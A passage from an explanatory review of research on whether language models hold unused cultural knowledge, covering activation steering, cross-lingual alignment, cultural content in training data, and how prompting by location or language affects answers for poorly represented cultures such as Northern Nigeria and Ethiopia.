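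Researchers disagree about which problem is more common. GPT-4o's answers moved much closer to Jordan's when a prompt mentioned Jordan, which suggests that the model had knowledge it wasn't using. The models that Miao and colleagues tested also seemed to have unused knowledge, since they could work out a user's country from hints but often answered in the wrong units. But in *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that most remedies assume models already have the knowledge, and that the later stages of training contain too little cultural material.

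### How activation steering works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. After each layer, the model's working state for that token is a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Activation steering changes these numbers while the model runs, without changing the weights.

The simplest version compares two sets of prompts that differ in one respect. For Turkey, the set D₊ might contain questions that begin with "I live in Turkey", and D₋ the same questions without those words. The researcher records the activation at one layer for every prompt, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

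v = (1/|D₊|) Σ h(x) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ h(x) over D₋

Here h(x) is the activation for prompt x, and |D₊| and |D₋| are the numbers of prompts. Averaging cancels out most of what is particular to each question and leaves the change that the mention of Turkey makes. When the model later answers a new question, the software adds this steering vector at the same layer:

h′(x) = h(x) + αv

The researcher chooses α, the strength. If it is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

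Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) with the mention of Turkey and (1, 2) without it. The steering vector would be (2, −1), and adding it with α = 1 would turn an activation of (0, 4) into (2, 3).

Steering applies a single average shift, which can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions about Turkey. If it produces the right answers, the model must already have held most of the relevant knowledge. Steering is therefore a test of the "unused" explanation as well as a possible remedy. A failure is weaker evidence, because another layer or strength might have worked.

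### Answers that appear once the model has a cue

GPT-4o answers orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answers green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and measures the same gap in seven models, using two-option questions about the United States, France, Russia, Turkey and Bangladesh. The gap is the share of local answers when an English prompt says where the user lives, minus the share when the prompt is in the local language and names no country.

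The gap averaged 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights and 22 for the version with 27 billion. In Bengali, it reached 68 points for Aya Expanse 8B, a model built to be multilingual. GPT-4o's gap was smaller, and some of it may reflect caution, because the model often refused to guess a name or a city without a cue. Putting one local word at the start of the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap even without a full statement of where the user lives.

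Veselovsky and colleagues then steered Gemma 2 9B using two different vectors. One came from English prompts on all four kinds of question, and the other only from questions about personal names. The table shows the percentage of local answers.

| Questions | No country named | Steered, all questions | Steered, names only | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 46.6 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 100.0 |
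| Personal names | 55.2 | 73.4 | 77.1 | 91.4 |
| CulturalBench | 74.2 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 88.2 |
| Questions written by OpenAI's o1-preview | 48.4 | 61.4 | 62.4 | 84.4 |

The names-only vector is the best evidence that the model has local knowledge it doesn't use. It contained nothing about cities, yet it nearly doubled the share of local cities. The model seems to have a general internal signal for answering from a particular culture's point of view.

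However, the questions about cities and names are easy. Each offers an American option and a local one, so a vector that only steered the model away from the American option would score well, and few people would doubt that a model knows Istanbul is in Turkey. On CulturalBench, whose questions were written by people, steering added 5 or 6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points on each score. The questions written by o1-preview have a different weakness, because a test written by a language model will mostly cover things language models know.

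Even on those questions, Gemma probably lacked some local knowledge. It chose the local answer 84.4% of the time when the prompt named the country, but choosing at random between the two options would give 50%. If Gemma had learned a share k of the answers and chose at random on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.844, so k is about 0.69. By this rough estimate, Gemma lacked the answer to about three questions in ten, or at least could not produce it with this prompt.

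Naming the country worked better than steering on every kind of question, but steering worked better in open-ended writing. Naming the country made a model's stories more alike and more stereotyped, while steered stories stayed as varied as those written without a cue.

### Reading and changing a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge in a model's activations. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B statements about 22 countries, with the countries' names removed, and trained a simple classifier to identify the country from the activations. It achieved a macro-F1 of 53.2%, against 4.5% by chance. (Macro-F1 is the average across countries of F1, which combines the share of a country's statements that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that country that are right.) A perfect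 score was impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many countries.

The classifier shows that the model distinguishes between cultures when given descriptions of them. But recognising something is easier than recalling it. Someone may recognise a Thai festival from a description yet be unable to name one without it, and the same could be true of a model.

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) compared recognition with recall in 18 open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with up to 35 billion parameters. The models reliably named Zeus, Jupiter and Thor, but were much less consistent with the corresponding figures in Finnish, Slavic, Egyptian and Chinese mythology. Yet their activations distinguished the traditions far better than the spelling of the names could, which indicates that the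 models represented the distinction but did not reliably use it in their output.

A classifier can also pick up information that a model never uses, so other researchers removed parts of the model to see what changed. *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that deleting certain internal features made models worse specifically at cultural tasks. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto et al. (2026) suppressed a set of neurons, which lowered scores on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% but hardly changed general language scores. Models therefore rely on this information. Neither experiment can measure how much cultural knowledge a model never learned, because researchers can only remove information the model already has.

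### What steering adds to a prompt

Khanuja and colleagues built their steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. People can interpret many of these features. One, for example, responds to olives and olive oil and is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey.

1. The team ran about 200 statements per country through the model and recorded how strongly each feature responded.
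2. They kept the features whose strength revealed most about the country.
3. They averaged each country's responses into a profile, p.
4. They subtracted the average profile of the other 21 countries: δ = p_target − p_others.
5. They used the autoencoder to convert δ back into an activation, and added it at every layer with strength α.

Two language models compared the resulting stories and other creative writing with what Gemma 2 9B wrote when the prompt said "I am from" followed by the country. Writing steered without this cue was judged more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. Its cultural details were judged rarer in 53% and less rare in 17%. When steering was combined with the cue, the writing was judged more faithful than with the cue alone in 55% of comparisons, and its details rarer in 59%.

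These results suggest that a prompt leaves some knowledge unused, but the comparison is biased towards steering. The prompt wording it used, "I am from…", had the weakest effect of the three tested in the earlier survey experiments. The team also chose the steering strength for each country by looking for the smallest value at which the steered text had a higher cultural score than the prompted text. Rarer details are also not necessarily more accurate or more useful to a local reader.

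Steering can also change more than intended. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried to move three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on the map of cultural values. Some models responded far more than others, and pushing a model along one axis of the map also moved it along the other. The two axes are also correlated among people, so the models may have learned this from human text.

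Activation steering also has a practical obstacle, since users must be able to edit the model's activations and providers of closed models don't allow this. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduces DISCA, a method that needs only the model's score for each possible answer. DISCA asks the model the same question under four personas built from a country's survey data, then moves the model's answer towards the personas' average. In tests covering 20 countries, which used moral dilemmas about car crashes, DISCA brought six of seven models 10–24% closer to human preferences and did better than activation steering. As with other survey-based personas, part of the gain may come from the survey data.

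### How aligning languages suppresses local answers

Post-training can hide knowledge that a model already has. Developers often want facts learned in English to be available in every language, so they use cross-lingual alignment, which makes the model's internal states more similar for sentences that mean the same thing in different languages. This helps with a question such as what percentage of the body is water, but it can do harm when the answer should vary by country, as with the number to call in an emergency.

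In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) measured both effects using Gemma 3 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They measured shared knowledge with Global MMLU, a set of academic questions. To measure local knowledge, they removed the country from BLEnD's questions, so that the language was the only cue to the country.

They tested four forms of alignment. The mildest form fine-tunes the model on translations of the same instructions and answers. Another directly rewards similar activations for a sentence and its translation. A third, a variant of DPO called cross-lingual optimisation, teaches the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. The last steers activations towards English while the model runs.

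All four methods raised the average score on academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered it on local ones. Cross-lingual optimisation gained 1.9 points on academic questions and lost 3.4 on local ones. The models also became more likely to choose an answer associated with the United States or Britain when the question was in a language other than English.

To test whether the model trained on translated instructions had lost its local knowledge, Han and colleagues steered it with a vector made from BLEnD questions with and without the country's name. Its BLEnD accuracy rose from 46.90% to 48.12%, while its score on academic questions fell slightly, from 59.74% to 59.60%. Steering towards English lowered BLEnD accuracy to 46.45% and raised the academic score to 59.90%.

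The conflict was weaker when the two vectors acted at different layers. Steering towards English worked best at layer 20 of 48, and steering towards the local culture worked best at layer 28. Applying each vector at its best layer improved both kinds of answer, even in the models with the strongest alignment.

The recovery was partial. The most strongly aligned models responded least to steering, and none returned to the original model's level of preference for American and British answers. Han and colleagues conclude that alignment permanently destroys some cultural detail. Their results show that part of the knowledge was only suppressed, but they don't establish that the rest is gone, because one vector per layer is a limited way to search for it. The original model was also far from neutral, choosing the American or British answer about 30% of the time when one was available, even after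 steering.

### Where cultural content drops out of the training data

Sahu and colleagues, at the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, looked at the data instead of the model. They had the language model Command A label 5.6 million training examples, conversations and test questions. The cultural labels cover knowledge (such as facts about a festival), social dynamics (how people behave towards one another), preferences, bias, and general cultural references. Other labels record the subject, task, place and language. The table shows the share of examples with some cultural content in seven datasets.

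| Dataset | Use | Cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Training in reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Supervised fine-tuning, written by volunteers worldwide | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, rated by people worldwide | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Real conversations with chatbots | 23.9% |

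Cultural content is common in the pretraining text, CulturaX, but scarce in three widely used post-training datasets. This is partly because post-training concentrates on skills with little cultural content, such as mathematics, which makes up 42% of the labelled examples in Dolci. But the share of cultural content also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88% in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci and 36% in UltraFeedback.

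The size of this drop is uncertain. Sahu and colleagues labelled whole documents for pretraining but only the user's prompts for post-training, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a place than a one-line request. They also sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each other language, so English makes up a far smaller share of their pretraining sample than of the web. The labels are also rough. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model's cultural labels and those chosen by most human annotators was 0.27 in English and 0.61 in Hindi, although the annotators often disagreed among themselves too.

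Comparing prompts only with other prompts avoids the problem of length. Real users' prompts include cultural topics about twice as often as Dolci's (23.9% against 12.1%). The results for Aya and PRISM also show that post-training data can be rich in cultural content if people from many countries write it.

Adding languages to a dataset increased the number of places it mentioned but soon stopped increasing its share of cultural content. Some places were also mentioned far more often than others. India appeared most often in both CulturaX and Dolci, and only one African and one South American country were among the 50 most frequent in CulturaX.

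Sahu and colleagues then tested two uses of the labels on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. The training data came from Dolci, with some of its prompts translated into 66 other languages. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the finished model further on only the cultural examples. In the second, they fine-tuned the pretrained model on all the data, adding the labels to the prompts and to the start of the answers. They randomly deleted many of the labels from the prompts during training so the model could not depend on receiving them.

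The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. The first row compares the result with the finished model, and the second compares it with the same fine-tuning without labels.

| Training | Judging social behaviour (NormAd) | Everyday facts (BLEnD) | Avoiding stereotypes (BBQ) | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural examples only | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −5.0 |
| All examples, with labels | +8.0 | −1.0 | +6.0 | 0.0 |

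The paper's most successful experiment doesn't test the claim in its subtitle, "You Can't Align What isn't in the Data". Both models in the second comparison trained on the same examples, so the labels can't have supplied missing facts. Accuracy on everyday facts also fell. More likely, the model learned to identify the kind of situation and the place before answering, which helped it use the knowledge it already had. The failure of the first experiment is weak evidence against adding new data, because that experiment only reused the cultural part of a general dataset.

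### What more local text adds

The CARE experiments come closer to testing whether knowledge is missing. Guo and colleagues tuned small models on native speakers' ratings, and Mistral 7B's score on Chinese culture rose only from 3.53 to 3.61 out of 10. Its answers about social norms and everyday common sense improved, but its scores fell from 3.03 to 2.43 on cultural entities and from 2.43 to 2.20 on language and proverbs. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning requires a model to have some basic knowledge already.

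This explanation fits the differences between subjects, since ratings can teach a model which answer is more tactful but can hardly teach it thousands of dishes and proverbs. But a low starting score doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. Llama 3.1 8B started almost as low as Mistral and gained more than a point with tuning. Mistral reached 4.37 without tuning when the prompt asked it to reason step by step, so it had more knowledge than its first answers suggested, and tuning failed to bring this out.

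The Swallow models, which other researchers had trained further on Japanese text, provide a more direct test of the effect of new data. The table shows average scores on CARE's Japanese questions.

| Model | Original | CARE tuning only | Japanese training only | Japanese training, then CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.63 | 3.11 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.09 | 5.28 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
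| Mistral 7B | 2.34 | 2.35 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

Japanese training added 1.1 to 3.1 points, and later preference tuning added another 0.1 to 0.4. With both, the 8-billion-parameter Llama overtook the ordinary 70-billion-parameter version, which scored 5.82. The gain was especially large for cultural entities, where Japanese training raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 2.20 to 5.63. A better prompt seems unlikely to have produced that gain.

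The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of missing cultural knowledge. The Swallow models had also learned to follow instructions in Japanese, so they may simply understand the questions better and write better Japanese. CARE's tuning used only 757 Japanese questions, far less material than continued pretraining uses, so the table can't show which method gives more for the same effort. If tuning needed prior knowledge, it should have worked better after the Japanese training. It did for Mistral, where the gain rose from 0.01 to 0.40, but the gains for Llama and Gemma became smaller.

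*BertaQA*, which tests models on trivia questions in English and Basque, suggests the same. Leading models of the time did well on topics of global interest but poorly on Basque culture, and continued pretraining in Basque helped.

### Why models keep choosing Japan

If missing data explained why a model defaults to certain cultures, that preference should already be visible after pretraining. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) looked for the training stage at which the preference appears. They wrote 1,320 questions such as "What traditional dances exist?" and translated them into 23 other languages. They told the model in each prompt to choose a place itself and answer briefly, then used another model to identify the countries in the answer.

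Eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, mostly chose a country where the language of the question is official. When they chose a different country, five models chose Japan most often, and a sixth chose Japan and the United States equally often. In English, the models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared versions of open models in English to trace this to a stage of training. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly the answers were spread among countries, where 1 means an even spread and 0 means every answer names the same country. The OLMo models are especially useful because their developers released a version from each stage.

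| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The spread narrowed during supervised fine-tuning, as answers shifted towards Japan and the United States, and later stages only partly reversed this. Entropy fell between the pretrained and final versions of seven of eight other open models, and rose from 0.70 to 0.71 in the eighth, Gemma 2 9B. Most of the final versions mentioned more countries than the pretrained ones did, but repeated a few of them far more often.

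These results favour the "unused" explanation, because the pretrained models could write about a wider range of places than the finished ones usually did. But a model can name a country without having learned much about it, and the pretrained models already favoured the United States. The comparison between stages is also imperfect, because a pretrained model continues text instead of following instructions and so needed a differently worded prompt. Its output may also be more random on any subject, in which case part of the narrowing has nothing to do with culture.

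The fine-tuning data doesn't easily explain the result for Japan. Sahu and colleagues found that India was the most common place in the prompts of Dolci, the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3. However, they didn't label the answers, and a model may learn from those which country makes a good example.

### Different problems for different cultures

Both explanations can be true of the same model, because its knowledge varies from one culture to another. Khanuja and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 9B towards Thailand beat the prompt on faithfulness in 19 of 25 comparisons and lost in three. The results for Greece, South Korea and Mexico were similar. For these countries, the model clearly had knowledge that the prompt had not brought out.

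For Egypt, steering alone won five comparisons and lost 11, but when the prompt also named the country, steering won 13 and lost five. The model already had the knowledge, but the steering vector alone had not identified the country clearly enough. The failure of one method is therefore a poor reason to conclude that a model needs new data.

All 22 countries had at least 500 statements in the study's source collection, so the study left out the cultures a model is most likely to know little about. None of the 22 is in sub-Saharan Africa. The six languages Han and colleagues studied are also well represented online. So the best evidence that models have local knowledge they don't use comes from places with plenty of text.

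A low bias score can mislead because it may reflect how little a model knows about a culture. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) examined what models associate with different cultures by transferring activations from one run of the model to another. It found a preference for Western culture inside the models, but cultures with little training data were less affected, probably because the models had too little knowledge of them to distort.

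Knowledge also varies by subject within one culture. Guo and colleagues asked Chinese speakers which of CARE's questions they could answer without looking anything up. They could answer all the questions about everyday common sense but only half of those about cultural entities. Web pages were better on entities, where the best of the top ten Google results scored 5.63 out of 10, compared with 2.90 on common sense.

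Yet GPT-4o scored 9.00 on the common-sense questions, higher than its 8.39 on entities. It must have learned the answers from text that is hard to find by searching. Guo and colleagues suggest that some of this text is in other languages, written by people explaining their habits to foreigners.

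## Does prompting help the least represented cultures?

A prompt can only draw on what a model has learned, so cultural prompting may fail the people whom models' default answers represent worst. Cultural prompting moved recent OpenAI models closer to 71–81% of countries on the map of cultural values, but the remaining countries could be the ones models have learned least about. DiSCo, the benchmark of everyday questions with four equally valid options, tests this more directly because it includes Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Indian state of Assam, whose options models choose least often by default.

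### Telling a model where the user is

Arora and colleagues tested three additions to DiSCo's questions:

- a location line, which says, for example, that the user is in West Java
- the location line plus a request for a locally appropriate, familiar choice
- a fact about each of the four options, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java, with no mention of where the user is

For the prompts with a location, each question was run once for every culture among its options, and the score is how often the model chose that culture's option. Choosing at random would score 25%. The table also shows the reported gap between four well represented cultures (Britain, the United States, South Korea and China) and the three least represented ones.

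| Model | Local option chosen, location line | Local option chosen, location and request | Reported gap, no context | Reported gap, location and request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.7% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8% | 66.1% | 0.122 | 0.159 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.6% | 63.7% | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.6% | 58.0% | 0.111 | 0.152 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 46.7% | 55.9% | 0.104 | 0.189 |
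| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.5% | 49.6% | 0.097 | 0.151 |

With the location line alone, every model followed the location much more often than chance, and adding the request raised that rate by another 7 to 11 points. GPT-5.4 Nano followed the location least often, even though it spread its default choices more evenly than DeepSeek or Llama did.

Even so, the reported gap grew in all six models. Arora and colleagues conclude that cultural prompting mainly benefits cultures that models already represent well and may deepen the inequality between cultures.

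### How a gap can grow while everyone gains

The gap between two groups can widen even when both are better served. As an invented example, suppose a model given no information about the user picks the British option in 50% of the questions that offer it and the Ethiopian option in 10%. When the prompt gives the user's location, the model picks the British option for 95% of British users and the Ethiopian option for 40% of Ethiopian users. The gap has grown from 40 percentage points to 55, but Ethiopian users get a local answer four times as often. Inequality has fallen if it is measured as a ratio, because the British rate was five times the Ethiopian rate and is now 2.4 times.

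DiSCo's own results include gains of this kind. Arora and colleagues measure the effect of the location line as "signal lift", which is how often the model chooses a culture's option with the line, minus how often it does so by default. For the three least represented cultures, the lift was 0.25 to 0.37 (Northern Nigeria), 0.28 to 0.41 (Ethiopia) and 0.27 to 0.41 (Assam), depending on the model. These lifts are smaller than the British ones of 0.44 to 0.58, but the paper describes the effect for these three cultures as near zero, which is inconsistent with gains of at least 25 percentage points.

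### The gap on a single scale

The gap itself also seems to mix the shares in DiSCo's default results with the selection rates used to calculate them, which aren't comparable. With four options per question, the twelve default rates add up to about 3, so each share is about a third of its rate. Britain's default share of 0.182, for example, corresponds to a rate of about 0.55.

When no location is given, the reported gap is a difference between shares. Arora and colleagues give no formula for the gap after steering. They refer readers to an appendix for full definitions, but the section they cite gives only the number of test runs.

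The figures indicate that the later gap is a difference between rates. Given the location and the request, models chose the local option about 60% of the time on average, so the twelve rates add up to about 7.2. If the average gap of 0.168 were a difference between shares of that total, the underlying rates would have to differ by about 1.2, which is impossible because a rate can't exceed 1.

The reported increase therefore seems to come from comparing shares before steering with rates after it. The table shows both as rates, using averages over the six models.

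| Cultures | No context | Location and request |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, United States, South Korea, China | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Northern Nigeria, Ethiopia, Assam | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.17 |

On this scale, the gap shrinks by almost half. The figures are estimates because the twelve cultures do not appear equally often in the questions, but only a very large error could mean that the gap actually grew.

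The lifts appear to have the same flaw. Adding the British lifts to a default rate of 0.55 would give an average above 1, so Arora and colleagues must have subtracted the share instead of the rate. Subtracting the rate gives lifts of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for Britain and 0.2 to 0.3 for Northern Nigeria. The location line probably helped Nigerian users more than British users, who had less to gain.

The finding that the least represented cultures are the hardest to steer models towards still holds. Even when the prompt included the location and the request, models missed the Northern Nigerian option in 59% of runs, the Ethiopian one in 52% and the Assamese one in 45%, the three highest miss rates in the benchmark. Some of these misses may be reasonable answers, since people in Ethiopia also eat toast, for example.

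A larger study had a similar result and used one scale throughout. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for advice in 9,261 everyday situations from 75 countries, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped birthday present. Two other models judged whether the advice matched the country's documented custom, which in Indonesia is to open the present later. When the prompt named no country, the share of matching answers was 22 to 26 percentage points higher for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points. However, many of the other 70 countries are well documented, so the study is less informative about places like Ethiopia than DiSCo is.

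### Adding facts about local customs

The four facts in DiSCo hardly changed the models' choices. Arora and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The divergence stayed below 0.02 for every model, and the combined British and American share went from 35% to 36%. Ethiopia's share rose from 3.0% to 4.5%, but Assam's fell.

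A list saying that Americans eat eggs and West Javanese people eat porridge gives a model no reason to choose either food for a user who could be anywhere. A model could understand all four facts in the list and leave its answer unchanged, so this result does not necessarily show, as they believe, that the preference is too deeply entrenched for facts to shift. GPT-5.4 Nano at least partly misused the list, choosing the option whose fact came first 42% of the time.

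Unlike DiSCo, Arif and colleagues combined facts with a location, as an app that looks up local information would. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the local custom.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| True custom | 76.0 | 77.4 | 82.4 |
| Country and true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
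| Country and false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

A relevant fact worked much better when the prompt also gave the country, and the combination helped for at least 74 of the 75 countries. This is an easy test, because the fact almost states the answer. It still shows that models depart from their default when the prompt supplies both a fact and a reason to apply it.

False information in a prompt overrides the models' correct knowledge just as readily. When the prompt stated the opposite of the real custom, all three models did worse than with no information. False claims misled them somewhat less on questions about countries they already handled well (correlations of 0.31 to 0.56). An app that retrieves a mistaken web page is therefore most likely to mislead people asking about the countries on which its model is least accurate.

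### Where naming a country fails

Prompts also fail for countries with plenty of text about them, as Luther and Brown found for France. The table shows how far the eight models they tested were from each country on average, summed over Hofstede's six cultural dimensions.

| Country | No country named | Country named | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 128 | 112 | −13% |
| India | 159 | 124 | −22% |
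| Iran | 141 | 146 | +4% |
| Japan | 209 | 169 | −19% |
| China | 210 | 173 | −17% |
| France | 164 | 186 | +14% |

Prompting brought the models closer to Japan and China, but they remained far from both. Five of the eight models moved further from Iran, most of all Llama 3.1 (from 68 to 136), GPT-4.1 (131 to 198) and Claude Opus 4 (145 to 191). The average distance from Iran rose only slightly because Mistral Large moved much closer, from 206 to 104. Luther and Brown suggest that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 overshoot, because their answers varied most with the country named but still didn't come close to those of most non-Western countries.

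*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), a companion study, covers only the United States and China but adds prompts in Chinese. In both studies, naming China in an English prompt moved GPT-4's answers further from China, from 121 to 175 points in the wider study and from 128 to 161 in this one. GPT-5 moved closer in both but was still more than 160 points away. The oddest result came from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. When told in Chinese to answer as an average person from China, it ended up 243 points from China and 63 from the United States, the study's closest match to the United States.

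A shortage of training text can't easily explain the failures for China, Japan and France. A model may answer questions about a country's food and festivals accurately but still wrongly predict how its people would rate job security or thrift. Neither study includes an African country, so neither can show whether results are worse for the least represented places.

A Princeton senior thesis, *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), found similar unevenness across eight models and eight countries on the map of cultural values. It also found that getting closer to a country and moving in the right direction do not always go together. In an invented example, a model starts at (0, 0) and the country is at (3, 0). A prompt that moves the model to (1.5, 2) reduces the distance from 3 to 2.5, though most of the movement is sideways. A prompt that moves it to (7, 0) sends it in exactly the right direction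 but increases the distance to 4. A smaller distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has captured a culture's values, and a larger one may only mean that the model moved too far in the right direction.

Newer models have a related weakness when they estimate everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 named societies had rated 150 situations, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various places. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the real ratings did. For a typical situation, the correlation between estimated and real ratings across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33.

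Errors were larger for less developed societies. Most of that association disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between situations. Estimates are still worse for societies with unusual norms, though, and poorer societies tend to have more unusual norms in this survey.

### Writing in the local language

Switching language is a natural way for users to cue a model to a culture, and it changes the answers. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* describes tests in which the answers of OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE shifted with the language of the prompt, and English prompts produced answers closer to values common in the United States. Such a shift is useful only if it brings the answers closer to the views of people who speak the language, and *Towards Measuring the Representation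 of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that this did not necessarily happen.

Naming the country usually works better. The table shows the six models' average distance from China in Luther and Brown's companion study.

| Prompt | Distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 225 |
| Chinese, no country named | 191 |
| Chinese, China named | 177 |
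| English, China named | 158 |

The best single result, 89, came from GPT-4.1 with a Chinese prompt that named no country, but on average the English prompt that named China did best. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, found much the same with ten models, 11 languages and 63 survey questions. Naming the culture improved the match with local values more than changing the prompt's language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. All ten models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

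Prompting in the local language can even make answers worse. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports that nearly all of 26 models, including models built for Arabic, matched local values less well in Arabic, Persian or Turkish than in English. The drop was smallest in Arabic. It may be because the models are less capable in these languages, which the study could not separate from a weaker grasp of the culture.

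*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found almost no difference in average cultural sensitivity between the local language (47.48%) and English (47.54%) across seven countries. But scores were higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and higher in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. This may be because much of the text explaining non-European customs, such as travel writing, is in English. With seven countries and differences of at most about 6 points, the pattern could also be chance.

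Writing in the user's own language affects models differently. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), it moved Claude towards collectivist values, while Gemini seemed to associate it with more individual autonomy.

In a test of 16 societies, Eriksson and colleagues found that prompting newer models in the language of the original survey modestly reduced their average error, by 0.02 to 0.11 points on a five-point range. These prompts also made the models distinguish more between societies, though not always more accurately. None of the four models reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. Arabic, English and French are each shared by many societies, so they are weak cues to culture for most of Africa.

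### Names and other hints

A user's name is an even weaker cue. *Prompt and Prejudice* found that names influenced the models' answers, but less reliably than naming the country did, and that the two effects were unrelated. A model that responds well to "Nigeria" may therefore not respond to a Nigerian name, or may respond to it differently.

Hints also require models to infer the user's country, and Miao and colleagues found that models often make this inference but don't act on it. Even when the prompts in DiSCo stated the location, models chose the Northern Nigerian option less than half the time, so a hint such as a name is unlikely to do better.

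People from poorly represented cultures therefore have good reason to name their country or region. The absolute benefit is large, at least for everyday choices. On the estimates above, a user in Northern Nigeria would get the local option about 9% of the time without a location and 41% with the location and the request. They gain ground in relative terms too, but they remain behind, since a British user who doesn't say where they live gets the British option about 55% of the time.

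## Does training on some cultures improve answers about others?

A user can name Ethiopia in a prompt as easily as France, but training needs examples, which are much harder to find for Ethiopia. For the CARE dataset, nine main raters judged answers about just three cultures. Nobody can repeat that for every culture, so training will help poorly documented cultures only if training on others also improves answers about them.

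A developer who trains a model on questions about Korea may hope that it will answer new questions about Korea better, and that it will also improve on Vietnam, which the training data left out. The improvement on Vietnam would be positive cross-cultural transfer, an improvement in performance on one culture caused by training or examples from another. The developer may also train one model on Korea, Vietnam and Egypt together, hoping that performance on each culture improves as much as it would if each had a separate model. A method can achieve one of these results without achieving the others.

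### New questions about a trained culture

CoCoA trains a model to prefer local items only when the sentence calls for them. Lee and colleagues tested it only on items and sentences they had kept out of training, and it did well.

Lee and colleagues trained separately for each combination of four models and ten languages, so their main results don't show transfer between languages. They planned to use the same weights for CoCoA's three losses throughout, but changed them for seven of the 40 combinations because the neutral Cultural Bias Score (CBS) was too far from 50. Korean needed different weights in three of the four models. For Llama 3.1 8B in Korean, raising the weight on the drift penalty from 1 to 20 brought the neutral score down from 69.1 to 51.3. A developer adding an eleventh language would therefore need labelled sentences to check the settings as well as to train the model.

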